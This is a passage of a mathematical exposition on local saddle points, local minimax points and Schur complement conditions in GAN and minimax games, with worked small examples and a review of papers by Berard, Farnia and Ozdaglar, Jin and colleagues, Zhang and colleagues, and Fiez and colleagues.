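A zero eigenvalue does not determine whether a point is a local saddle point, but a clearly negative one in the generator's block shows that it is not. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020) looked for such negative eigenvalues in two types of GAN. In the first, the generator maximises log D_y(G_x(z)), the alternative objective that Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested. The second, WGAN-GP, compares distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other, and penalises the discriminator's gradient.

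They trained both on three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, with one hidden layer of 100 units in each network,
- MNIST, with a standard convolutional architecture,
- CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a residual network.

For the mixture they used the extragradient method, which takes a trial step before each actual step. For the images they used the optimiser Adam and a variant with a similar trial step, and reported mainly on the variant. They then examined the weights that had performed best during training.

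A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store. Berard and colleagues therefore worked with products of the matrix and a vector, which automatic differentiation supplies without ever forming the matrix. They first stacked the gradients of both players' losses, each taken in that player's own weights, into one vector. The Jacobian of this vector is its matrix of derivatives. In a zero-sum game, the Jacobian has the rows

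(A, C) and (−Cᵀ, −B).

Berard and colleagues then used a standard numerical routine to find the eigenvalues of largest magnitude from the products alone. They did this for the whole Jacobian and for its two diagonal blocks, which are the Hessians of the players' own losses. They plotted the top 100 block eigenvalues for the mixture and the top 20 for the image models.

The blocks show whether each network could improve if the other stayed fixed. When both networks are updated, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine what happens near the point. If they all have positive real parts, small gradient steps bring the weights back to the point after a slight disturbance. If some also have nonzero imaginary parts, the weights circle the point as they return.

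In all six combinations of objective and dataset, the generator's block had negative eigenvalues, so the generator was not at a local minimum of its own loss and none of the end points was a local saddle point. For the first type of GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was not at a local minimum of its loss either. The models still worked well. On MNIST, their Inception scores, which measure image quality and variety, were 8.97 and 9.46, compared with 9.9 for real digits. The Jacobian eigenvalues also indicated that most of the end points were stable, with the WGAN-GP mixture model an exception. Berard and colleagues attribute the stability to the discriminator's constant reaction, which can hold the generator in place much as a rotating saddle can hold a ball.

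The evidence against a local minimum is stronger than the evidence for stability. One negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a local minimum, but stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have a positive real part, and the largest few cannot establish that. Berard and colleagues describe the gradients at the end points as small, but the scales of their plots for the image models start at around 100, so the weights may still have been some way from a stationary point. A point that is not stationary cannot be a local saddle point either, but this possibility weakens the claim that training had converged to something else. The first type of GAN is also not zero-sum, so its generator block is not the A of the minimax payoff. WGAN-GP is closer to the theory, and its generator had negative eigenvalues too.

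Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, the published version of their preprint, tested for local saddle points without using second derivatives. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a local saddle point, no small change to the generator can lower its objective. In all six runs the objective fell quickly from the start, while the generated images deteriorated until they were useless. Because the discriminator was no longer updated, the generator could exploit its weaknesses without producing better images.

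Farnia and Ozdaglar note that this agrees with the eigenvalue measurements. The freezing test alone cannot distinguish a stable point that is not a local saddle point from a run that has not yet converged. In either case, the GANs produced good images without reaching a local saddle point.

### Why some GAN games have no local saddle point

Some GAN games have no local saddle points for training to find. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved this for the original GAN when the data are Gaussian and more spread out than the generator's samples. They also proved it for a broad family of related objectives and for two GANs based on transport costs. In each case, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its samples by some vector u while the best discriminator stays fixed. For the original GAN and the related objectives, this loss is strictly concave in u, so it has no local minimum in the interior.

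One of the transport games is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let the generator output z + u, where z is standard normal and the min-player chooses only the shift u. The discriminator is D(s) = s²/4 + bs, and the max-player chooses only b. The coefficient 1/4 is the best one against samples with standard deviation 1. The payoff is

E[D(s)] − E[Dᶜ(z + u)],

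where s is a real sample and Dᶜ(v) is the maximum over s of D(s) − (v − s)²/2. The maximisation gives Dᶜ(v) = (v + b)² − v²/2, and taking averages leaves

f(u,b) = 1/2 − u²/2 − 2ub − b².

The only stationary point is (0,0), where A = −1. With the discriminator fixed at b = 0, the generator gains by shifting its samples in either direction, so the game has no local saddle point. Yet u = 0 is the best shift, because it centres the samples on the data. The best reply to u is b = −u, which gives the envelope φ(u) = 1/2 + u²/2, with its minimum at u = 0.

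The preprint allows u to be any vector, while the published theorem limits its length to some t. In this example the limit does not create a saddle point at the boundary, although it could in other cases. At u = t the best reply is b = −t and the slope of f in u is t, so the generator gains by moving u back towards zero.

The result depends on the data being spread more widely than the samples. If the data instead have standard deviation 1/2, the best coefficient in D changes, the same calculation gives A = 1/2 and B = −1/2, and (0,0) is a saddle point. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove the corresponding general statement for the two transport-based GANs. A saddle point can therefore exist even when the generator cannot reproduce the data.

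This matters in practice because common forms of regularisation stop the generator from matching the training set exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider the classical equilibrium of little interest even without regularisation, because a generator that reproduces the training set has only memorised it.

### Proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar replaced the fixed discriminator with one that may react, at a price. For a penalty strength λ, they define the proximal payoff

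f_λ(x,y) = the maximum over y′ of f(x,y′) − λ‖y′ − y‖²,

where the norm measures the distance between the two discriminators as functions. A λ-proximal equilibrium of f is a Nash equilibrium of f_λ. Equivalently, y* is a best reply to x*, and for every x

f(x*,y*) ≤ the maximum over y′ of f(x,y′) − λ‖y′ − y*‖².

As λ tends to infinity, the penalty prevents the discriminator from reacting, and the definition becomes that of a global saddle point. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the equilibria are the global minimax points. Every equilibrium for one value of λ is also an equilibrium for every smaller value.

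In the shift game, Farnia and Ozdaglar's norm averages the squared difference between the two discriminators' slopes over the data, which here is (b′ − b)². At b = 0, the proximal payoff is

1/2 − u²/2 + u²/(1 + λ).

This has its minimum at u = 0 when λ is at most 1, so (0,0) is a λ-proximal equilibrium for exactly these values. For this game, the general theorem guarantees an equilibrium at λ = 1/2, well within the range. In any quadratic game with B negative definite and the ordinary Euclidean norm, the curvature that the min-player meets is

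A − C(B − 2λI)⁻¹Cᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. It equals the Schur complement at λ = 0 and approaches A as λ grows.

A large penalty weight λ can make the inner maximisation concave and therefore easy, but the game may then have no equilibrium. For the two transport-based GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that, under some assumptions, the generator closest to the data gives an equilibrium for some positive λ. One assumption is that certain sets built from the optimal discriminators are convex, which is hard to check for a real network.

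They also repeated the freezing test with the proximal payoff at λ = 0.1, approximating the discriminator's reaction by 50 optimiser steps. The objective and the images changed little in five of the six runs. In the sixth, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the objective still fell, but by about a third as much as before. The trained GANs thus looked much more like proximal equilibria than like local saddle points. But λ = 0.1 is a weak penalty, so the test mainly shows that the generator stays in place because the discriminator can react.

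Training on the proximal payoff raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 in all four configurations tested. One score rose from 2.52 to 4.23, and the other three rose by 0.4 to 0.6. Part of the improvement may come from training the discriminator for 20 optimiser steps per generator step instead of the usual 5.

### Later work

Papers continued to use local saddle points after these measurements. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) describes them as the only solutions one can expect to find with local gradient information, and defines them by the semidefinite conditions. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) uses the proximal equilibrium instead. The ordinary duality gap at a pair (x*,y*) is φ(x*) − ψ(y*), which is zero only at a global saddle point, so it can stay large in a GAN that has trained successfully. The proximal duality gap replaces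 f with f_λ.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the right definition of local optimality in nonconvex games was still debated. New algorithms for finding local saddle points continue to appear, including those in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) and *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025). Local saddle points remain a sensible goal for games with simultaneous moves. For GANs, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) analyses local convergence through the eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian, which depend on the mixed block C. These eigenvalues show whether training will stay near a point, but not in what sense the point is optimal for a generator that moves first.

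## Local minimax points and the Schur complement test, 2019 to 2020

A min-player who moves first must account for the max-player's reply, which the definition of a local saddle point leaves out. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) proposed a local definition that includes it in *Minmax Optimization*, the first draft of their 2020 paper. They were responding to a criticism of gradient descent ascent, in which the min-player takes gradient steps downhill while the max-player takes them uphill. Several groups had treated its stable points as meaningless for the game when they were not local saddle points. Jin and colleagues argued that this was a flaw in the definition of a local saddle point rather than in the stable points.

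### Why the order of play matters

At a local saddle point of adversarial training, the classifier's weights x* are optimal against one fixed set of perturbations y*. Jin and colleagues object that nobody needs such a classifier, because an attacker chooses the perturbations after the engineer has set the weights, and would choose different ones for different weights. The engineer wants the classifier that does best once the attacker has adapted, which is a minimax point. They make the same case for GANs, where the aim is to find the best generator against a discriminator that responds to it.

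One could reply that the order of play stops mattering once the players may randomise. Even then, Jin and colleagues show, minimax points remain the thing to look for. Suppose that f changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that X and Y have diameter at most D. A min-player who picks N points and plays each with probability 1/N can then come within τ of the best that any randomisation achieves, provided that N is at least of the order of

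d(LD/τ)² log(LD/τ),

where d is the number of coordinates of y. Choosing the N points is itself a minimax problem, whose payoff is the average of f over them. Solving it, along with the corresponding problem for the max-player, gives an approximate equilibrium in randomised play.

In the game sin(x + y), each player needs to randomise over only two points to play optimally. If the min-player commits to a single x, the max-player can choose y to make the payoff 1. If the min-player instead chooses x or x + π with equal probability, the two sines cancel for every y and the average payoff is 0. The max-player can guarantee an average of 0 in the same way, so neither player can do better by randomising differently.

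Since finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, Jin and colleagues looked for a local substitute.

### A response radius that tends to zero

A point (x*,y*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ above zero and a function h, with h(δ) tending to 0 as δ does, such that for every δ between 0 and δ₀

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ the maximum of f(x,y′) over ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ)

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. The left half is the same as for a local saddle point. The right half lets the max-player respond: if the min-player moves by up to δ, the max-player may move by up to h(δ). Setting h(δ) = 0 rules out any response and gives back the local saddle point, so every local saddle point is also local minimax.

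In the game −x² + 5xy − y², the payoff at the origin is 0, so the min-player gains by moving unless the max-player can reply and keep the payoff at 0 or above. For positive x, the smallest such reply solves 5xy − y² = x², which gives y = (5 − √21)x/2, or about 0.209x. A response radius of h(δ) = 0.21δ is large enough for this reply, so the origin is a local minimax point.

The radius has to tend to zero because a reply from far away would make the notion non-local. Evtushenko's definition allows such replies, as the earlier example with replies at −π and π showed. But Jin and colleagues set no rate at which h must shrink, and they explicitly allow h(δ)/δ to grow without limit. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what this freedom is for:

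f(x,y) = −x² + xy³.

To keep the payoff at or above 0 after the min-player moves to x, the max-player needs |y| to be at least the cube root of |x|. A move of 0.001 requires a reply of 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and a move of 0.000001 requires a reply 10,000 times as large. The required reply still shrinks to zero as the move does, so a max-player confined to any ball around 0 can keep the payoff at or above 0 after every sufficiently small move. A definition that required h(δ) to stay below a fixed multiple of δ would exclude the origin.

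The first draft also required h to be continuous. The final version drops this requirement and proves that it did not change the definition. A larger radius h only gives the max-player more replies, so any h that satisfies the definition can be replaced with a larger, continuous one that still tends to zero.

### The same definition through local envelopes

The function h is awkward to work with, and Jin and colleagues give an equivalent form that does without it. For a continuous f, the point (x*,y*) is local minimax exactly when

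- y* is a local maximiser of f(x*,·), and
- for some ε₀ above zero, x* is a local minimiser of the local envelope φ_ε for every ε between 0 and ε₀.

Let q(ε) be the distance the min-player can move from x* before φ_ε falls below f(x*,y*). The second condition requires q(ε) to be positive for every small ε. The response radius h(δ) is the smallest ε for which q(ε) is at least δ, so h is in effect the inverse of q. For −x² + xy³, the local envelope is ε³|x| − x², which is nonnegative as long as |x| ≤ ε³, so q(ε) = ε³. Its inverse is the cube root found above.

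Checking every small ε sounds laborious, but a lemma by Zhang and colleagues reduces the work. Suppose that y* maximises f(x*,·) over the ball of radius ε₀, and that x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε for one smaller radius ε. Then x* remains a local minimiser if the max-player may choose from any set N that contains the ball of radius ε and lies inside the ball of radius ε₀. The proof takes one line. For x near x*,

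max over N of f(x,y) ≥ φ_ε(x) ≥ φ_ε(x*) = f(x*,y*) = max over N of f(x*,y).

The first step holds because N contains the smaller ball, and the last because y* is still the best choice in N when x = x*. Enlarging the ball, up to radius ε₀, therefore preserves optimality. So any single sequence of radii falling to zero is enough for the test, since every other small radius is larger than some radius in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues also used the lemma to remove the assumption that f is continuous.

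The choice of norm does not matter either. In two dimensions, a square of half-width ε contains the disc of radius ε and fits inside the disc of radius 1.42ε. If x* passes the test for arbitrarily small discs, it also passes for the squares around them, and vice versa. The balls of any two norms on a finite-dimensional space can be nested in this way, so all norms give the same local minimax points.

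Zhang and colleagues call a point uniformly local minimax if one neighbourhood of x* works for all the radii ε in some sequence falling to zero. No single neighbourhood works in the example −x² + xy³, because the one in which x = 0 is optimal has half-width ε³ and shrinks to nothing as ε does. When f is continuous, the uniformly local minimax points are exactly the local saddle points. This is because φ_ε(x) tends to f(x,y*) as ε tends to zero, so f(x,y*) is at least f(x*,y*) on the fixed neighbourhood, which is the missing half of the saddle inequality.

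### Deriving the Schur complement test

Without constraints, every local minimax point of a continuously differentiable f is stationary. The gradient in y is zero because y* is a local maximiser. For the gradient in x, let the min-player move to x* + s, and let y′ be the best reply within the response radius. At x* itself, y′ does no better than y*, so

f(x* + s,y′) − f(x*,y′) ≥ f(x* + s,y′) − f(x*,y*) ≥ 0.

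The left-hand side is approximately ∇ₓf(x*,y′)ᵀs. As s shrinks, y′ approaches y* because h tends to zero. So ∇ₓf(x*,y*)ᵀs cannot be negative for any direction s, and the gradient must be zero.

For the second-order test, suppose that B is invertible. Since y* is a local maximiser, B is negative semidefinite, and being invertible it is then negative definite. The implicit function theorem supplies a smooth function y(x), defined near x*, with y(x*) = y* and

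∂f/∂y (x,y(x)) = 0.

Because B is negative definite, f(x,·) is strictly concave close to y* for every x close to x*. The point y(x) is therefore the unique best reply in a small ball, and near x* the local envelope equals the smooth function

F(x) = f(x,y(x)).

Differentiating the equation for y(x) gives Cᵀ + By′(x*) = 0, so y′(x*) = −B⁻¹Cᵀ. This is how fast the best reply moves as x moves. The derivative of F has one term from x and one from y(x), but the second vanishes because ∂f/∂y is zero along the curve, which leaves

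∇F(x) = ∇ₓf(x,y(x)).

Differentiating once more at x* gives

∇²F(x*) = A + Cy′(x*) = A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The Schur complement, familiar from quadratic games, is thus the curvature of the local envelope for any smooth f with invertible B. The usual tests for a minimum of F now give the conditions that Jin and colleagues state:

- At a local minimax point where B is invertible, both gradients are zero, B is negative definite and the Schur complement is positive semidefinite.
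- A stationary point where B is negative definite and the Schur complement is positive definite is a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues call it a strict local minimax point.

The two statements differ only when the Schur complement is positive semidefinite with a zero eigenvalue. Whether the point is local minimax then depends on higher derivatives of F, as in ordinary minimisation.

The Schur complement is A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ. When B is negative definite, the term −C B⁻¹ Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, so the max-player's reply can only add to the curvature in the min-player's variables. If A is positive definite, the Schur complement is too, so every strict local saddle point is a strict local minimax point. The converse is false, because the Schur complement can be positive definite even when A has negative curvature in some direction.

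Exchanging the players gives the test for a strict local maximin point, which requires A to be positive definite and B − CᵀA⁻¹C to be negative definite. A point that is both local minimax and local maximin is a local saddle point, because the minimax property makes y* a local maximiser against x* and the maximin property makes x* a local minimiser against y*.

For a large network, this test takes more computation than the saddle-point test. Multiplying a vector by the Schur complement requires solving a linear system in B, whereas the saddle-point test needs only products with A and B.

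### Three small games

For f = −x² + 5xy − y², B is −2 at the origin and the Schur complement is 10.5, so the origin is a strict local minimax point, although it is not a local saddle point. Farnia and Ozdaglar's GAN results led to a similar case, the game 1/2 − u²/2 − 2ub − b² between a generator that shifts its samples and a discriminator that adjusts its slope. In this game A = −1, B = −2 and C = −2, so the Schur complement is −1 + 2 = 1, and the best generator passes the Schur complement test even though it fails the saddle test.

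The game sin(x + y) falls into the gap between the two conditions. Wherever x + y = π/2, all three second derivatives are −1, and the Schur complement is

−1 − (−1)(−1)(−1) = 0.

Every such point is local minimax, even though the sufficient condition fails. If the min-player moves by s, the max-player moves by −s and restores the payoff of 1, so the local envelope is flat near x*. Changing the payoff to sin(x + y) − x⁴ leaves A, B and C the same at (0, π/2), but the point is no longer local minimax, because the local envelope becomes 1 − x⁴, which the min-player can lower by moving either way.

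At the points of sin(x + y) where x + y = 3π/2, B is 1, so the max-player is at a minimum and the points are not local minimax. They are local maximin. The game therefore has infinitely many points of each kind, and no point is both.

The third game is a GAN with one parameter on each side. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number x, and the discriminator gives any number s the score −ys. The gap between the real and the artificial score is then xy. With a penalty on the discriminator's slope, of strength ρ above zero, the payoff is

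f(x,y) = xy − (ρ/2)y².

At the origin, A = 0, B = −ρ and C = 1, so the Schur complement is 1/ρ. The origin is a local saddle point, since f(x,0) = 0 for every x, but the strict saddle test is inconclusive because A is zero. The Schur complement test shows that the origin is a strict local minimax point. All of the curvature in the envelope x²/(2ρ) comes from the discriminator's reply y = x/ρ.

A weaker penalty makes the curvature larger but confines it to a smaller region. The reply x/ρ stays within the max-player's ball only while |x| is at most ρε. Beyond that, the local envelope is ε|x| − ρε²/2. As ρ tends to zero, the parabolic region shrinks to the origin and the envelope becomes ε|x|, the envelope of the game xy. The origin is still local minimax at ρ = 0, but the test no longer applies because B is zero.

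### The error in the first necessary condition

The first draft claimed more about singular B than is true. Its second-order necessary condition, which became Proposition 19 in the final numbering, required B to be negative semidefinite and

vᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)v ≥ 0

for every v such that Cᵀv lies in the range of B. The matrix B† is the Moore–Penrose inverse, which inverts B on its range and is zero on the directions that B sends to zero. The condition on v has a sensible purpose. If Cᵀv lies outside the range of B, the max-player has a direction in which f(x*,·) is flat to second order but which becomes profitable as soon as x moves along v. In a quadratic game this puts a corner in the envelope, and no curvature condition is needed. The game xy − x² is an example: B is 0 and C is 1, so the condition applies only to v = 0, and the negative A does no harm.

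The game −x² + xy³ is a counterexample to the proposition. At the origin, A = −2 and B = C = 0, so Cᵀv = 0 and every v satisfies the range condition. The proposition would therefore require −2v² ≥ 0, which is false for every nonzero v, even though the origin is a local minimax point. The envelope again has a corner, ε³|x|, but it comes from the third-order term xy³, which does not affect the second derivatives at the origin.

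Guojun Zhang and Yaoliang Yu pointed out a technical issue with the proposition, which the final version of the paper acknowledges but does not describe. The issue is fairly clear from the change in the statement. The final proposition still requires B to be negative semidefinite, but it requires a positive semidefinite Schur complement only when B is negative definite. Zhang and colleagues explain in their own paper that the earlier condition is right for quadratic functions but does not account for critical directions and higher-order derivatives. They support this with two examples, −x² + xy³ and −x² − y⁴ + 4xy². Only the first is a counterexample, because the origin of the second, as shown earlier, is not a solution for the min-player. The sufficient condition did not change.

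### Where global and local minimax points part ways

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local one. In games, a global minimax point need not be local minimax, as the point (0,−π) of 0.2xy − cos y showed. That point is not stationary, but stationary global minimax points can fail to be local minimax too. Zhang and colleagues show this with the payoff x³y on the whole plane. The global envelope is infinite unless x = 0, so (0,1) is a global minimax point, and both gradients vanish there. But a max-player restricted to within ε of y = 1, with ε below 1, cannot make y negative. If the min-player chooses a negative x, the best reply is y = 1 − ε, and the payoff is (1 − ε)x³, which is below the payoff of 0 at (0,1).

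A game on a closed and bounded domain can also have no local minimax points at all, even though a continuous payoff always has a global one there. The example of Jin and colleagues is

f(x,y) = y² − 2xy, with x and y between −1 and 1.

For any fixed x, the payoff is convex in y, so its local maxima lie at the ends. The end y = 1 is a local maximum as long as x is below 1. The max-player's best local reply is then to stay at y = 1, where the payoff is 1 − 2x, and the min-player can lower it by increasing x. This works until x = 1, where the payoff becomes (y − 1)² − 1 and y = 1 is a minimum. By symmetry, at y = −1 the min-player keeps decreasing x until y = −1 is no longer a local maximum, so no pair satisfies both halves of the definition.

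The global minimax points of this game are (0,1) and (0,−1). The global envelope, 1 + 2|x|, has a corner at 0 because the max-player can jump from one end to the other. A max-player limited to small moves cannot make that jump, so the min-player has no reason to stay at 0.

Jin and colleagues give conditions that rule out this problem. Suppose that, for every x, all local maxima of f(x,·) are global maxima, and that f(x,·) is strongly concave near each of them, meaning that it curves downward at a rate bounded away from zero. Then every global minimax point is local minimax. For x close to x*, strong concavity guarantees that f(x,·) has a local maximum within (‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖ + 1)‖x − x*‖ of y*, and by assumption this maximum is global. The local envelope (the maximum over y near y*) therefore equals the global envelope (the maximum over all of Y) for these x. If the domain is also closed and bounded,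 and the maximisers are interior, as the proof assumes, then a local minimax point exists.

The game sin(x + y) meets these conditions, since every local maximum in y has the value 1 and the curvature −1. Both y² − 2xy and 0.2xy − cos y violate the first condition, because away from x = 0 one of two competing local maxima is lower than the other. Jin and colleagues point out that researchers have established the required properties in several popular machine learning problems. In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered losses, which suggests that the max-player's local maxima tend to have similar values, but the condition requires equal values. Strong concavity is harder to defend for a discriminator network, because its weights can change in some directions without affecting its output, which makes B singular.

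A local minimax point also guarantees less than the order-of-play argument might suggest. That argument concerns an attacker who can choose any allowed perturbation after seeing the classifier, whereas a local minimax classifier is optimal only among nearby classifiers and only against an attacker who adjusts the perturbations slightly. But Zhang and colleagues prove that if the payoff is convex in x and concave in y, an interior point is local minimax exactly when it is stationary, and exactly when it is a global saddle point.

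### Differential Stackelberg equilibria

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) also reached this test, through Stackelberg games, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. In their setting, the leader minimises a cost f₁ and the follower minimises a separate cost f₂. They allowed separate costs because regularisation and altered objectives often make GAN training something other than zero-sum. The follower's reply r(x) solves ∂f₂/∂y = 0. A pair (x*,r(x*)) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if f₁(x,r(x)) has a zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian at x*.

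The printed definition omits a condition used in the proofs, that f₂ has a positive definite Hessian in y. Without it, the definition would admit the origin in the zero-sum game x² + y², where y = 0 solves the follower's equation and the leader's curvature is 2, but y = 0 is the max-player's worst choice. With the condition included, the differential Stackelberg equilibria of a zero-sum game (f₂ = −f₁) are exactly the strict local minimax points. Fiez and colleagues equate them with local minimax points in general, which is slightly too broad, because sin(x + y) has local minimax points where the Schur complement is zero.

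One of their examples is a market with two firms, where the price is 100 minus total output and the unit costs are 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. If the leader produces x, the follower's best output is (98 − x)/2, which leaves the leader a profit of (46 − x/2)x. The leader's profit is largest at x = 46, where the follower produces 26 and the leader earns 1,058. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the follower stayed at 26, the leader would do better to cut output to 34.5. At the Nash equilibrium, the leader earns about 940. In general, a leader whose follower always has a unique best reply does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game with a saddle point, strong duality holds, so the leader gains nothing by moving first.

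The same calculation works for a GAN that learns a variance, the one-dimensional case of another of their examples. The data have mean 0 and variance σ², the generator multiplies standard normal noise by v, and the discriminator scores a number s by ws². The generator minimises w(σ² − v²). The discriminator maximises the same quantity minus a penalty (η/2)w², which the generator's cost does not include. The discriminator's best reply is w = (σ² − v²)/η, so the generator's cost after the reply is (σ² − v²)²/η. At the correct value v = σ, the discriminator's weight is 0, which makes the generator's own second derivative 0, so the point fails the strict Nash test. It passes the Stackelberg test because the curvature after the reply is 8σ²/η, which is positive.

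Fiez and colleagues show that part of this carries over to any GAN whose generator can reproduce the data, under the common assumption that the discriminator is zero near the equilibrium. Then A = 0, and if B is negative definite, the Schur complement −C B⁻¹ Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, so the necessary condition holds. The sufficient condition also requires Cᵀt to be nonzero for every nonzero t, which means that every small change in the generator's weights must alter the discriminator's gradient. A generator with redundant weights fails this requirement because some changes in its weights don't affect its samples.

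The max-player's reply can offset negative curvature in A along only a limited number of independent directions. In directions t where Cᵀt = 0, the Schur complement has the same curvature as A. If the max-player controls n variables, these directions form a subspace with at most n fewer dimensions than the min-player's space. The Schur complement can therefore be positive definite only if A has at most n negative eigenvalues. In a GAN, a discriminator with few weights cannot offset negative curvature along many independent directions in the generator's parameters.

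In their GAN experiments, Fiez and colleagues found that simultaneous gradient steps can settle at points that are Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, and that both networks perform well there. The published version, *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020), criticises the field for treating such problems as simultaneous-move games by default.

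Berard and colleagues measured negative eigenvalues in the generator's block of trained GANs. These eigenvalues rule out a local saddle point, but the GANs could still be at a strict local minimax point if the discriminator's response adds enough curvature. Confirming this requires the Schur complement, which cannot be computed from the blocks A and B alone. One of the models trained on CIFAR-10 was not at a local minimax point, because such a point requires y* to be a local maximiser and the model's discriminator was not at a local optimum.

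## Second-order conditions when the maximiser's Hessian is singular, 2020 to 2022

The Schur complement test uses the inverse of B, which doesn't exist in many games. In the bilinear game xy, B is zero at every point. In games between neural networks, B is often singular because different weights can produce the same network. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, point out that a theory restricted to invertible B may miss meaningful solutions in overparameterised training.

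When the maximiser's Hessian B is singular, the necessary condition of Jin and colleagues requires only that both gradients are zero and B is negative semidefinite, so it does not restrict the curvature the min-player faces. The payoff −x² satisfies this condition at the origin, although the min-player gains by moving x in either direction. Zhang and colleagues used the older theory of envelopes to derive conditions that also apply when B is singular.

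### How B becomes singular

The game −x² + 5xm − m², in which the max-player chooses m, passes the Schur complement test at the origin. Suppose the max-player instead sets m through two weights, as m = w₁w₂ − 1. At x = 0 and w = (1,1), m is 0 and every entry of B is −2. B is singular because the weights can move along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 without changing the payoff. The same happens at any local maximiser y* with such a curve through it. The payoff has no curvature in the direction of the curve, and since B is negative semidefinite, it sends that direction to zero.

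With the extra weight, the max-player can still produce any m near 0, so the local envelope is still 21x²/4 near x = 0. But B is no longer negative definite, so the sufficient test no longer applies.

In the game xy, the maximiser can gain by moving along the flat direction once x changes, which produces the corner in the local envelope. In the two-weight game, the maximiser gains nothing by moving along the curve, whatever the value of x. A condition for singular B therefore has to distinguish these two cases.

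### A necessary condition for any B

Let (x*,y*) be a local minimax point and let t be a direction in which the min-player can move. Zhang and colleagues prove that one of the following holds:

- The local envelope φ_ε has a positive slope along t for every small ε.
- The slope is zero for every small ε, so that t is a critical direction, and

tᵀAt + limsup v₊(z)²/(2u(z)) ≥ 0 as z approaches y*.

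As before, u(z) is what the max-player loses by playing z instead of y* while x stays at x*, and v(z) is the rate at which the payoff at z grows as x moves along t. The second term is Kawasaki's extra curvature. The theorem assumes that f and its first two derivatives in x are continuous, but doesn't require B to be invertible.

Kawasaki's formula takes the largest such sum over all the maximisers that share the critical slope, but this condition involves only y*. This is enough because the formula holds for every small ball. Each ball contains a maximiser at which the sum is nonnegative, and these maximisers approach y* as the balls shrink. The limsup cannot drop at y*, because replies near the maximisers are eventually also near y*. The sum at y* is therefore nonnegative too.

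If B is invertible, the condition reduces to the Schur complement test. B is then negative definite, so y* is the only active reply in a small ball. The x-gradient is zero there, which makes every direction critical. For a nearby reply z = y* + w, the second-order expansion gives u ≈ −½wᵀBw and v ≈ tᵀCw, so the extra term is the largest value of

(tᵀCw)²/(−wᵀBw).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most −tᵀCB⁻¹Cᵀt, and w = −B⁻¹Cᵀt attains the bound when Cᵀt is nonzero. Adding tᵀAt gives the curvature of the Schur complement along t.

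The condition also handles the redundant weight correctly, without requiring a matrix inverse. In the two-weight game, u = m² and v = 5m for t = 1, so the extra term is 25/2 and the total is 10.5, the same as with a single weight.

The extra term can also be infinite. In the game

f(x,y) = −x² + xy − y⁴,

the reply z loses u = z⁴ and gains at the rate v = z, so v²/(2u) = 1/(2z²), which grows without limit as z approaches 0. No negative A can outweigh this. Direct calculation agrees: the best reply is the cube root of x/4, and the envelope is about 0.47|x|^(4/3) − x². It has slope zero at the origin, but it rises faster than any parabola, so the origin is a local minimax point. The y⁴ term is what removes the corner. Without it the envelope would be ε|x| − x², and neither direction would be critical.

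### Four payoffs with the same second derivatives

The four payoffs below all have A = −2 and B = C = 0 at the origin. The origin is a local minimax point in two of the games but not in the other two, so no test that uses only these blocks can determine whether it is one. The last two columns give the left-hand side of the second-order condition in the critical directions.

| Payoff | Critical directions | t = 1 | t = −1 | Is the origin local minimax? |
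|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x² | both | −2 | −2 | no |
| −x² + xy³ | neither | not needed | not needed | yes |
| −x² + 4xy³ − y⁶ | both | 6 | 6 | yes |
| −x² + 4xy² − y⁴ | both | 6 | −2 | no |

In the game −x² + xy³, the term ε³|x| gives the envelope a positive slope in both directions away from x = 0, so the second-order condition applies in neither direction. Applying it anyway would give −2 and wrongly rule out a local minimax point.

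Zhang and colleagues use the last game in the table to show that higher derivatives matter, and they call its origin a local minimax point. But their calculation covers only t = 1, and their own theorem rules out the origin for t = −1.

Replacing the even power of y with an odd one repairs the example. In the game −x² + 4xy³ − y⁶, a reply z lowers the payoff at the origin by u = z⁶, and the payoff then changes at the rate v = 4z³t as the min-player moves in direction t = ±1. The max-player can give z the same sign as t, so some replies make v positive whichever way the min-player moves. The extra term is 16z⁶/(2z⁶) = 8 in both directions, and adding the −2 from −x² gives 6. The substitution s = y³ confirms this, since the payoff becomes −x² + 4xs − s², which is largest at s = 2x and gives the envelope 3x². If the max-player is confined to a ball of radius ε, this holds for |x| up to ε³/2.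 The origin is therefore a local minimax point, and all of the positive curvature comes from derivatives of order four and six.

With more variables, some directions can be critical and others not. Zhang and colleagues give the example

f(x,y) = −x₂² + x₂y₂³ − (y₁ + y₂)² + 2x₁(y₁ + y₂).

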